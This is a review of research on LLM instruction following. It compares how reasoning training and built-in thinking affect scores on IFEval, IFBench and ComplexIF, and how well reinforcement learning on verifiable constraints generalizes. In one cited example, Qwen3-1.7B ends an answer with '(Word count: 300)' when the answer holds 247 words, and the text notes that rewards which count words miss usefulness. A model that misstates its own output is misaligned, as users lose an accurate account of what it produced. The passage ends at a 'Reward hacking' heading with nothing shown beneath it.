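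Fine-tuning a model on traces from another model that follows instructions better can still make it worse at following them. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that scored 79.7 on IFEval and fine-tuned it on traces from Qwen3-32B, which scored 87.4. The Olmo model's IFEval score fell to 76.0, and its score on AIME 2025, a test of mathematical reasoning, fell from 58.8 to 52.8. They suspect that the new traces were worse than the ones the model had already been trained on.

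Ren, He and colleagues (2025) report a much smaller loss in *Beyond the Trade-off*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning data that included instruction-following examples, and its loose prompt-level accuracy on IFEval fell only from 73.9 to 72.3. It lost more on tests of complicated requests, falling from 55.1 to 49.4 on FollowBench and from 66.1 to 63.3 on ComplexBench. But the training raised its average on six reasoning and knowledge tests by only about two points, so the small loss on IFEval may partly reflect how little the training changed the model.

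### What each stage of training changed

A released model's final score combines the effects of every stage of its training, but three developers have published scores from along the way.

DeepSeek tested its model immediately before and after a stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores:

| Version | Most recent training | IFEval | AIME 2024 |
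|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, straight from the base model | 46.6 | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand readable traces | 71.7 | 59.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and other data | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 83.3 | 79.8 |

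The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the most informative. The AIME score rose by 15 points, while the IFEval score rose by 0.3, or fewer than two prompts. If better reasoning always made instruction following worse, a gain that large should have noticeably lowered the IFEval score. The training at this stage also rewarded reasoning traces that stayed in one language, but that has little to do with IFEval's constraints.

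IFEval is only one test, and results on general chat were mixed. During the same stage, the model's score fell from 77.0 to 73.2 on Arena-Hard and rose from 50.1 to 55.8 on AlpacaEval, two tests in which a judge compares responses. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the same figures in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature*, and conclude that reasoning training had only a limited influence on tests of user preferences.

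R1-Zero scored only 46.6, but there is no score for its base model, so we can't tell whether training made it worse at following instructions. Dev1 started from the same base and scored 25 points higher after training on a few thousand examples. This suggests that R1-Zero had never properly learned to respond to ordinary requests, so it may have had little instruction-following ability to lose.

The IFEval score rose by another 11.3 points between Dev2 and the final R1. This was a new gain rather than a recovery, because the score had not fallen during the reasoning stage. The later training also didn't reduce the model's mathematics score, which ended higher than R1-Zero's. Training on general requests can't account for all of the IFEval gain, because both later stages included reasoning problems. The final run lasted 1,700 steps and used general instructions and preference rewards only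 in the last 400.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter model after three stages:

| After | IFEval, thinking on | IFEval, thinking off | AIME 2024, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 73.0 | not available | 83.8 |
| Training to switch thinking on and off | 78.4 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| General reinforcement learning | 85.0 | 83.2 | 81.4 |

The first row has no earlier score for comparison, so it doesn't show whether reasoning training raised or lowered the IFEval score. But 73.0 is fairly high for a model trained only on mathematics, code, logic and science after the base model stage. The developers had even removed general writing requests from the problems they used for its traces.

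In the second stage, the instruction-following examples had no reasoning traces, and the examples with traces came from the earlier reasoning problems. The model's IFEval score with thinking on still rose by 5.4 points, so it seems to have applied what it learned about instructions with thinking off to its thinking mode.

Qwen's math and coding scores also fell slightly as its instruction following improved. Over the last two stages, IFEval rose by 12 points, while AIME fell by 2.4 and LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell by 2.7. The Qwen team suggests that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialized abilities, and says it accepted this trade-off to make the model more versatile. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a 2.4-point fall is weak evidence by itself.

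Ettinger and colleagues report scores after every stage for Olmo 3 Think, at both of its sizes:

| After | 7B: IFEval | 7B: IFBench | 7B: AIME 2025 | 32B: IFEval | 32B: IFBench | 32B: AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 77.9 | 30.0 | 57.6 | 83.9 | 37.0 | 66.2 |
| Preference training | 75.9 | 28.3 | 62.7 | 80.6 | 34.4 | 70.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.2 | 41.6 | 64.6 | 89.0 | 47.6 | 72.5 |
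| Longer reinforcement learning (Olmo 3.1) | – | – | – | 93.8 | 68.1 | 78.1 |

Preference training, which was meant to improve reasoning, is the stage that most resembles a trade-off. Mathematics scores rose at both model sizes, while IFEval and IFBench scores fell. The exact size of the larger model's IFEval drop is uncertain because the developers give its two scores as 83.7 and 82.3 elsewhere.

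Development runs of the 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern more strongly. In one, the AIME 2025 score rose from 58.8 to 66.3 and the IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 75.2. The IFEval score fell even though the Qwen model that wrote the preferred responses scored 25 points higher on that benchmark than the one that wrote the rejected responses.

But the loss was avoidable. In a run for the version without reasoning traces, the same kind of preference data raised MATH from 65.5 to 79.1 but lowered IFEval from 83.2 to 78.6. When the developers added pairs that a GPT model had judged, IFEval recovered to 83.0 and MATH reached 80.0.

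Olmo 3's large gains in instruction following from reinforcement learning can't be credited to mathematics and code, because almost 30% of the prompts at that stage were requests with verifiable constraints. Some of these constraints were types used in IFEval, so the model trained directly on what that test measures. The results still show that one run can improve both mathematics and instruction following. When the developers extended the 32-billion-parameter model's training from 750 steps to 2,300, its score rose by 5.6 points on AIME 2025 and by 20.5 points on IFBench.

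Another Olmo experiment comes close to testing whether reasoning training helps a model that answers without writing a reasoning trace. The developers trained two versions of an early 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, one from the base model and one from a model already fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The second version scored 84.7 on IFEval, while the first scored 81.0. The second also did better at mathematics and code. But roughly one in six of the reasoning examples contained precise constraints, so the advantage could come from those examples, from the mathematics, or from more training.

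### Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning releases

Developers often release a reasoning model and a direct-answering model from the same family, which seems to offer an easy comparison. Ettinger and colleagues tested their own pairs and two from Qwen3-VL, a family that handles images as well as text:

| Family | IFEval: reasoning | IFEval: non-reasoning | IFBench: reasoning | IFBench: non-reasoning |
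|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 88.2 | 85.6 | 41.6 | 32.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 93.8 | 88.8 | 68.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 85.5 | 87.8 | 40.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 85.5 | 88.1 | 55.1 | 37.2 |

The reasoning versions scored higher on IFBench in all four pairs. On IFEval, the Olmo reasoning models scored higher and the Qwen ones slightly lower. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning models are generally worse at following instructions, but they don't show that reasoning training caused the differences.

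The two Olmo versions differ in much more than reasoning. The developers used different preference data for Instruct and kept its responses short. In reinforcement learning, they gave Instruct 38,000 requests with constraints and Think about 30,000. They limited Think to 32,000 tokens per response and Instruct to 8,000 or 16,000, depending on model size. They had also trained both versions on reasoning traces.

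The measured benefit of reasoning also depends on the length of the final training run. After 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter Think model scored 89.0 on IFEval, almost the same as Instruct's 88.8. Another 1,550 steps increased its lead over Instruct to five points on IFEval, and from 8 points to 28 on IFBench.

Thinking at test time could also explain part of the gap. In the same tests, Qwen3-32B scored one point lower on IFEval and six points higher on IFBench with thinking on than with it off. The Qwen3-VL pairs show the same pattern, but Qwen3-32B used the same weights in both modes.

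## Does thinking before answering help the same model?

Thinking before answering helps some models follow instructions and hurts others. On IFEval, turning built-in thinking on usually changes a model's score by less than five points in either direction. On the harder constraints in ComplexIF, it adds 12 to 15 points. The largest losses come from an earlier experiment in which researchers prompted models to reason. Most of those models had no trained thinking mode.

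### Telling a model to reason step by step

Li and colleagues gave each model the same requests twice. The first time, the model answered directly. The second time, they prompted it to think step by step about the constraints, write its thinking after "THINK:", and put its response after "ANSWER:". By their count, reasoning before answering lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench, where some constraints depend on others. They later extended the comparison to more than 20 models and reached the same conclusion.

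These are some of the IFEval results, measured by loose constraint-level accuracy. The last column shows the results of a remedy in which a classifier decides when the model should reason.

| Model | Answers directly | Reasons first | Reasons when a classifier predicts a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 59.0% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 85.6% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9% | 79.5% | 85.8% |
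| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6% | 57.7% | 68.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 53.0% | 56.4% | 55.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 90.4% |

The researchers illustrate each of their four patterns of help and harm with a pair of responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

- Reasoning helped with structure. One request was for a fashion company's name in double angle brackets, and the model had to repeat the request first. The direct answer skipped the repetition, and the reasoned answer included it.
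- Reasoning helped with exact wording. A cover letter had to end with a phone number and nothing after it. The direct answer added a period, which the reasoned answer left off.
- Reasoning hurt when the model concentrated on content and neglected a simple rule. A hotel advertisement had to repeat the request and use no commas, and the reasoned answer contained a comma.
- Reasoning hurt when the model added something that broke a rule. An Italian haiku about a yacht also had to avoid commas, and the program failed the reasoned response for containing some.

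The two harmful examples don't support their patterns well. The comma in the advertisement came from an extra sentence of the request that the reasoned answer repeated and the direct answer didn't. In the haiku example, the commas were in the reasoning, which the program had checked along with the poem, and the poem had none.

The researchers say they scored only the answers, so the haiku may be an isolated mistake. But another result also suggests a scoring problem. They report an IFEval score of 16.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on reasoning traces, even without the step-by-step prompt. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the same model 39.9% under strict prompt-level scoring, which normally gives lower scores. If the scoring program sometimes checked the reasoning as well as the answer, some of the measured harm is a scoring error.

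### Attention as an explanation

To test whether reasoning draws attention away from the constraints, Li and colleagues measured how much attention the words stating them received, averaged over the whole answer:

attention drop = average when answering directly − average after reasoning

Attention to the constraints fell in most cases, but that would happen even if reasoning did no harm. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 300 tokens, each gets 1/300. Adding a 300-token reasoning trace cuts each share to 1/600, even though the constraints still get as much attention as any other tokens.

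The drop in attention was larger on average when reasoning caused a failure than when it prevented one. This makes attention a more plausible cause, but the published comparisons cover only two models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. A focus on content might also cause both the drop in attention and the failure, without the drop causing the failure. To test whether attention is the cause, researchers would have to change it directly and see whether compliance changed.

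Reasoning length doesn't seem to explain the failures. On IFEval, the correlation between reasoning length and change in score ranged from −0.18 to +0.15 across the models. If longer reasoning did damage by diluting attention, these correlations should be clearly negative. On MathIF, compliance fell as reasoning got longer, but longer reasoning also tended to go with harder problems.

### Thinking only when it should help

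Li and colleagues got their most consistent improvement by having a model reason only when a classifier predicted a benefit. For each model, they labeled every request by whether reasoning had helped the model meet more constraints, then trained a classifier on half of the requests and tested it on the other half.

Using a classifier to decide when to reason recovered much of the loss from reasoning, but mostly by turning reasoning off. Of the 13 models with published IFEval scores, 10 scored higher when they always answered directly than when they followed the classifier. The comparison is slightly uneven because the classifier's scores come from only half of the requests. The clearest success was Qwen2.5-7B, which scored five points higher with the classifier than with direct answering.

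The classifiers were right about 75% to 92% of the time on validation data, but high accuracy is easy to reach if reasoning rarely helps. If it improves the result on only one request in ten, a classifier that never predicts a benefit is right 90% of the time.

The researchers also tried three other remedies. Having a model review and revise its response raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 57.7% to 74.3%, but lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench. When models could choose whether to reason, they reasoned too often. Adding worked examples to the prompt sometimes lowered scores sharply, cutting Llama-3.1-70B's from 77.3% to 44.5%.

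### A model trained to think

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic trained to answer with or without thinking, lost only 0.4 points on IFEval. On ComplexBench, its built-in thinking lowered its score from 69.8% to 69.0%, while the step-by-step prompt lowered it to 67.0%. Trained thinking may therefore do less harm than prompted reasoning, though this evidence comes from only one model.

Other results, however, suggest that thinking helps Claude 3.7 Sonnet follow instructions. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* lists instruction following among the abilities that thinking improves. *Anthropic brings ‘extended thinking’ to Claude* (Buntz, 2025) gives IFEval scores of 93.2% with thinking and 90.8% without. With gaps this small, differences in scoring or settings could decide whether thinking appears to help.

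### Turning built-in thinking on and off

A step-by-step prompt adds text to the request, and that text might itself affect the answer. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoided this by using models whose thinking can be turned on or off. The weights and the request stayed the same in both modes, and a program removed the thinking trace before checking the answer. The study covers five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models.

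The scores below are strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval. "Helped" is the share of prompts the model passed only with thinking on, and "hurt" is the share it passed only with thinking off.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change | Helped | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48% | 58.96% | −3.52 | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01% | 70.61% | −2.40 | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05% | 73.75% | −1.30 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
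| Qwen3-14B | 76.52% | 75.97% | −0.55 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16% | 73.94% | −2.22 | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06% | 49.72% | +1.66 | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37% | 64.70% | +3.33 | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40% | 63.40% | 0.00 | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98% | 72.46% | +1.48 | 10.4% | 8.5% |

Every Qwen3 model did slightly worse with thinking on, while three of the four Hunyuan models did slightly better. For each Qwen3 model, the result changed on between 10% and 20% of prompts, but the overall drop was small because many of these changes cancelled out.

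The helped and hurt columns make it possible to check whether a change could be due to chance. For two runs on the same 541 prompts, the 95% margin on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √(number helped + number hurt) ÷ 541

For Qwen3-1.7B, thinking helped on 45 prompts and hurt on 64. The margin of error is 1.96 × √109 ÷ 541, or 3.8 points, slightly more than the 3.52-point fall. None of the nine changes is larger than its margin. The five Qwen3 falls aren't independent results, because they come from related models and the same prompts.

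Qwen3-14B would pass about 81% of prompts if a user always chose the better mode for each one, compared with 76.5% with thinking always off. No method of choosing between these two sets of responses could do better.

### Planning and precision constraints

Senthil Kumar compared the effect of thinking on each of IFEval's 25 constraint types and sorted them into three groups:

- Planning constraints, which improved or held steady, require a model to keep track of the whole response. The five types include word counts, letter counts and a minimum number of highlighted sections.
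- Precision constraints, which got worse, depend on exact details. The nine types include using no commas, writing entirely in lowercase, ending with a set phrase and repeating the request word for word.
- The other 11 types, which showed no consistent change, are called neutral.

In the building manager's request, the limit of 50 to 70 words is a planning constraint. A rule against commas would be a precision constraint. The number of bullet points and the ban on the word "leak" are neutral constraints.

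The changes in pass rate, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Planning | Neutral | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, all five sizes | +5.3 | +0.6 | −8.5 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | +20.1 | +4.1 | −9.6 |
| Hunyuan-4B | +16.0 | +1.6 | −5.3 |
| Hunyuan-7B | +10.6 | +1.6 | −9.2 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | +16.1 | +3.3 | −7.4 |

The Qwen3 row can't confirm that the groups are real, because Senthil Kumar created them after seeing the Qwen3 results. The precision group consists of constraints that consistently got worse, so its average had to be negative. Some constraints would look consistent by chance. If each of the 25 types were independently as likely to rise as to fall in each of the five models, about one would fall in all five. Nine is many more than that, but the models are related and share prompts, so their results aren't independent.

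The Hunyuan rows are better evidence because the groups were fixed before that comparison. All four models improved on planning constraints and got worse on precision constraints. This suggests the pattern isn't unique to Qwen3, although it comes from one test and two model families.

The pattern is more convincing than the names of the groups. Counting paragraphs, sentences or bullet points requires planning much as counting words does, yet all three are neutral. Someone who knew only the definitions would probably put several constraints in the wrong group.

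The groups also conflict with some of Li and colleagues' findings. In their examples, reasoning helped models end with an exact phrase or wrap a response in quotation marks, but Senthil Kumar found that thinking made both less likely. Li and colleagues also list word limits among the things that reasoning harms, while word counts are in the planning group. In both studies, reasoning could interfere with rules about commas and lowercase, and it could help with counting letters.

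The *Qwen3 Technical Report* adds to the doubt that thinking helps models follow length instructions. On the Qwen team's own test of creative writing to a target length, Qwen3-32B scored 73.5 with thinking and 87.3 without. That test measures how far a response is from its target length, whereas a 600-word response can pass an IFEval instruction to write at least 300 words. Thinking might therefore help a model reach a minimum without helping it hit a target.

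### How much of the precision loss comes from longer answers?

A longer answer has more places to break a rule such as "use no commas". Senthil Kumar therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of answers with similar word counts:

| Difference in length allowed | Pairs kept | Change on planning | Change on precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 |
| Up to 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 |
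| Up to 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 |
| Up to 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 |

In the matched pairs, the loss on precision constraints shrinks from 8.5 points to about 2, while most of the gain on planning constraints remains, so length seems to account for much of the loss. But these pairs exclude the cases where thinking changed the answer most, and a response can be longer because something else has gone wrong. For example, a model stuck repeating itself will produce a long answer and probably break other rules too.

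A few very long answers seem to cause the increase in average length. In the four larger Qwen3 models, the median answer was 2 to 9 words shorter with thinking on, but the mean was 11 to 34 words longer. Any explanation of the precision loss therefore has to account for both the very long answers and the typical ones.

### Plans that the answer doesn't follow

A model can think about a constraint and still break it. In one of Senthil Kumar's examples, Qwen3-1.7B had to write two poems totaling at least 300 words. It planned two poems of 150 words each in its trace and ended its answer with "(Word count: 300)", but the answer had only 247 words.

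In another example, Qwen3-4B had to write an employee evaluation form with fewer than six uses of the letter "i". In its reasoning trace, the model spelled out possible headings letter by letter and settled on a total of five. The finished form contained 69, because the model had mostly counted the i's in the headings and ignored the text below them.

To look for this problem more widely, Senthil Kumar used a program trained on search results to measure how closely each trace related to its constraint. The correlation between relevance and success was only 0.02 for planning constraints, about 0.15 for neutral constraints, and about −0.05 for precision constraints. This suggests that mentioning a constraint isn't enough, but it doesn't show that good reasoning is useless, because a trace can be relevant without being correct. In both examples, the model would have needed to draft the full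 answer and count that.

### Are all the changed results caused by thinking?

Senthil Kumar also tried to find where in the model the changes began. For each constraint the model met in one mode but not the other, the experiment copied internal values from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time. It copied only values computed as the model processed the prompt, before it started writing. The model then wrote a new response.

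This repaired an average of 32% to 58% of precision failures and 14% to 40% of planning failures, depending on model size. Senthil Kumar thinks the difference is a sign that planning gains depend more on what happens while the model writes its trace than precision gains do.

One problem with this interpretation is that Qwen3 processes text from left to right, and the empty trace that turns thinking off comes after the user's request. The model should therefore compute the same values for the request in both modes, and copying them should change almost nothing. The repairs may have come from rerunning the model with tiny numerical differences or a slightly different setup. This would also explain why the choice of layer or component to copy made little difference.

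If so, many of the changed results could have gone either way, and the 10% to 20% of prompts that flipped would overstate how many results thinking changes. Running each mode several times would show how many prompts flip even when the mode stays the same.

### Generation settings can reverse the result

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives IFEval scores for the same five Qwen3 models in both modes, also as strict prompt-level accuracy. In those results, every model did better with thinking on:

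| Model | Scores in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, off → on | Scores from Senthil Kumar, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.2% → 72.5% | 62.48% → 58.96% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 73.01% → 70.61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% → 85.0% | 75.05% → 73.75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.8% → 85.4% | 76.52% → 75.97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.2% → 85.0% | 76.16% → 73.94% |

Both evaluations used the same models and test, so differences in training or test difficulty can't explain this disagreement. One known difference is the decoding method. Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The Qwen team used sampling, which allows some randomness, with separate settings for each mode.

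Greedy decoding can be especially harmful when a model writes a long trace. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 9B, with thinking on and greedy decoding, got stuck in repetition loops and reached its token limit on 72.9% of ComplexIF's program-checked tasks. With the recommended settings, which include a repetition penalty, it reached the limit on 2.1%.

Something similar may have happened to a smaller extent in Senthil Kumar's tests. Scores with thinking on were 9 to 14 points below the Qwen team's, while scores with thinking off were only 6 to 8 points below. Of the 4,170 constraint results, 3,868 had a valid trace and were included in the trace analysis. Loops could account for some of the missing 7%.

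But decoding may not be the whole explanation. The lower scores with thinking off suggest that the two setups also differed in other ways. Hunyuan models also mostly gained from thinking under greedy decoding. Senthil Kumar repeated the Qwen3 tests with two other random seeds, and the scores changed in the same directions. But greedy decoding makes no random choices, so those repeats don't test ordinary sampling.

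### Larger gains on ComplexIF

Xu and colleagues found much larger benefits on ComplexIF's program-checked tasks, which take their constraints from IFBench. They turned thinking on and off in two Qwen3.5 models and varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS 120B, which has no setting that turns reasoning off.

| Model and setting | Tasks with all constraints met | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
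| Qwen3.5 9B, thinking off | 16.0% | about 700 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, thinking on | 28.0% | 5,300–6,100 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, thinking off | 22.3% | about 700 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, thinking on | 37.6% | 5,300–6,100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, low effort | 12.7% | 767 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, medium effort | 16.5% | 1,217 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, high effort | 23.1% | 4,088 |

These gains are too large to be due to chance. With 1,245 tasks, the margin of error on Qwen3.5 27B's 15.3-point gain would be less than four points even if the two runs had used separate tasks. Thinking also raised scores more than the larger model size did. With thinking off, the 27-billion-parameter model scored only about seven points higher than the 4-billion-parameter one.

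Qwen3.5 27B used about 3,100 tokens per passed task with thinking off and roughly 14,000 to 16,000 with thinking on. When a program can check the constraints, a developer could use those tokens to generate about eight direct answers instead of turning thinking on, and keep one that passes. Comparing the two approaches would show whether thinking is the better use of the extra computation.

Xu and colleagues suggest that thinking lets a model plan around the constraints and check them, but they didn't test this explanation. Their comparison also leaves out ComplexIF's semantic instructions, so it doesn't show whether thinking would help a model write for people who are learning English.

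### Why the results differ

Part of the difference between the studies probably comes from how the models reasoned. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested had not been trained to use a separate reasoning trace, and those models had most of the large losses. The Claude 3.7 results on ComplexBench also fit this explanation. But the older study also separated the reasoning from the answer differently, so its larger losses could partly reflect scoring.

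A better test would use one model in three conditions: built-in thinking on, thinking off, and thinking off with a prompt to reason step by step. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) includes all three in its experiments on whether models stop reasoning when told to. It also shows that Qwen3-4B often writes out reasoning in its answer even with thinking off, so turning thinking off does not guarantee an answer without reasoning. Running IFEval in these three conditions would help separate the effect of trained thinking from the effect of the prompt.

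Newer training may also have made thinking more useful. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen3-32B's thinking and non-thinking modes tied on IFEval before general reinforcement learning, and thinking led by 1.8 points afterward. On Multi-IF, a multilingual test with several turns, thinking went from 0.6 points behind to 2.3 points ahead. These changes are small, but they fit the idea that models have to learn how to use their reasoning to follow instructions.

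Whether thinking helps could depend on how hard the constraints are, even when the training stays the same. When Ettinger and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, thinking lowered its IFEval score by one point and raised its IFBench score by six. The six-point gain is only weak support, because it is about the size of the margin of error on a 300-prompt test. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), which tests instructions that go against a model's trained habits, also suggests this. In one of the test's two languages, Qwen3-235B's thinking version scored 54.2% and its non-thinking version 40.3%. But the developers trained the two versions separately, and the thinking version did far worse in one of the eight categories, scoring 5.9% compared with 34.8%.

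A ceiling on IFEval scores is a weaker explanation for the losses. Claude 3.7 had little room to improve on its 90.6%, but a ceiling can only limit a gain, not cause a loss. In Senthil Kumar's tests, Qwen3-1.7B started at 62.5% and had more room to improve than any other Qwen3 model, yet its score fell the most.

The mix of constraints in a test could also reverse the overall result. In the Qwen3 results, thinking raises the pass rate by 5.3 points on planning constraints and lowers it by 8.5 points on precision constraints. With those effects, thinking would raise the overall pass rate on a test of only these two groups if planning constraints made up more than about 62% of it, and lower it if they made up less. Many IFBench constraints involve counting or positioning words, so they may favor thinking more than IFEval's do. But nobody has sorted them by the same rule, and Senthil Kumar's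 groups may not apply to them.

The two sets of Qwen3 scores show that the testing setup alone can change the direction of a small effect. The opposite results for Qwen3 and Hunyuan under the same setup suggest that the model matters too, although neither family's changes are clearly beyond chance. The large gains on ComplexIF could come from newer training, harder constraints or both. Xu and colleagues didn't compare thinking on and off in an older model such as Qwen3-32B, so their results can't show how much comes from each. Testing Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on both IFEval and ComplexIF, with each model's recommended settings, would separate the two effects.

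## Does training directly on constraints produce a general skill?

Training directly on constraints makes models better at following constraints that weren't in their training, but the gains are smaller when the new constraints are less like the trained ones. It can also make responses worse in other ways, because a program that counts words doesn't measure whether they are useful. Mathematics scores changed little in the experiments that measured them.

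### Rewarding each constraint

Pyatkin and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI applied RLVR to constraints in four steps:

1. Take a request from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and attach up to six constraints, using a list of known conflicts to avoid contradictions. The constraints come from IFEval's 25 types, with a wider range of values, and from the researchers' own 29, called IFTrain.
2. Have the model write 16 responses.
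3. Run a checking program for each constraint on each response and add up the results.
4. Update the model with GRPO.

The reward for one response is

reward = Σ (check result × multiplier × weight)

where the sum covers every constraint in the prompt. Suppose a model writes four versions of the water notice, which has four verifiable constraints, and every multiplier and weight is 1. One version meets all four constraints, two meet three, and one meets two. The rewards are 4, 3, 3 and 2, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Olmo 3's all-or-nothing rule would give rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and treat the last three notices as equally bad.

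Partial credit matters most when a prompt is hard. If the four notices met 3, 3, 2 and 2 constraints, the all-or-nothing rule would give them all 0, and the model would learn nothing from them. Summing the constraints met would still give the first two a higher reward.

These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge to compare responses to ordinary requests.

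| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, after preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Finished Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| Trained on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

Pyatkin and colleagues compare their model with the finished Tülu 3 and report that scores rose from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench, though their results tables give 44.6 instead of 45.9. Their training started from the earlier model in the first row, so it added 11.1 points on IFEval and 19.1 on IFBench. Both gains are far too large to be due to chance.

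Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though neither test has more than three per prompt.

### How new were the new constraints?

None of IFBench's constraints was supposed to appear in training, but several closely resemble training constraints. The training and test lists both include a rule, worded almost identically, that requires a keyword at a given position in a given sentence. One training constraint requires a palindrome, and a test constraint requires ten. Another constraint requires the model to copy a span of text, which it locates by counting characters in training and words in the test. Other test constraints, such as using only words whose length is a prime number, have no obvious counterpart in training. The scores are broken down only by broad category, so they don't show how much of the 19-point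 gain came from the constraints that resemble training ones.

The gains varied by category. The model's score rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on word-level constraints and from 35.2 to 64.3 on formatting, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on counting.

Pyatkin and colleagues also tested whether a model can apply a familiar constraint with unfamiliar numbers. In one version, the training prompts set a maximum of 20 to 40 sentences and the test prompts a maximum of 1 to 20. Models trained this way scored consistently lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range, so they had partly learned to handle particular numbers. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the test's own range, and often better.

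In a third experiment, the researchers left out one category of constraint at a time from training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores the most, while leaving out letter case or formatting made almost no difference. The formatting result is weak evidence that practice on some constraints carries over to others, because the starting model had little left to learn about formatting. It already met 94.2% of IFEval's formatting constraints, compared with 68.6% of its length constraints.

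### Reinforcement learning compared with preference training

The same checking programs can also produce data for preference training. Pyatkin and colleagues had five models respond to their prompts, then paired a response that met every constraint with one that broke at least one. They trained on the same prompts with DPO and with GRPO:

| Starting model | Test | Before | After DPO | After GRPO |
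|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Fine-tuned only | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| With earlier preference training | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| With earlier preference training | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO led clearly on IFEval, by nine or ten points. On IFBench it led by 3.4 and 1.3 points, which could easily be chance with 300 prompts. Reinforcement learning was much better at teaching the practised constraints, but this comparison doesn't show that it taught a more general skill. The second model also reached only 30.6 on IFBench in this comparison, against 44.6 in the main experiment. On unfamiliar constraints, the training data and settings seem to have mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

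DPO also has the practical disadvantage of needing a response that meets every constraint, and even the best of the five models produced one only 26% of the time. Of the responses that met every constraint, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and 2% were to prompts with five. GRPO with partial credit can learn from a prompt that no model has fully solved.

### Starting from a base model

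Pyatkin and colleagues also trained base models, using a prompt template that asks for reasoning before the answer. They compared these with models that had already been through fine-tuning:

| Family | IFEval: from base | IFEval: from fine-tuned | IFBench: from base | IFBench: from fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2 | 92.2 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
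| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

The base models did worse on familiar constraints and better on unfamiliar ones, though the OLMo base model's two-point lead on IFBench is within the margin of error. The researchers credit reasoning for the better results on unfamiliar constraints, but the base models also had a higher limit on response length (10,240 tokens instead of 2,048) and were trained without a penalty for moving away from their starting point.

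Another of their results makes reasoning a less likely explanation. After they trained the fine-tuned Qwen model on a mixture of single-turn and multi-turn prompts, it scored 54.8 on IFBench with its ordinary template, slightly more than the base model's 53.7. More varied training data therefore closed the gap without the special prompt for reasoning.

After training on constraints, the base models did poorly on benchmarks other than IFBench. The Qwen model solved only 15.3% of GSM8K's primary-school math problems and scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of ordinary fine-tuning. They have no scores from before the constraint training, so they can't rule out that it also lowered the results.

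### Reward hacking

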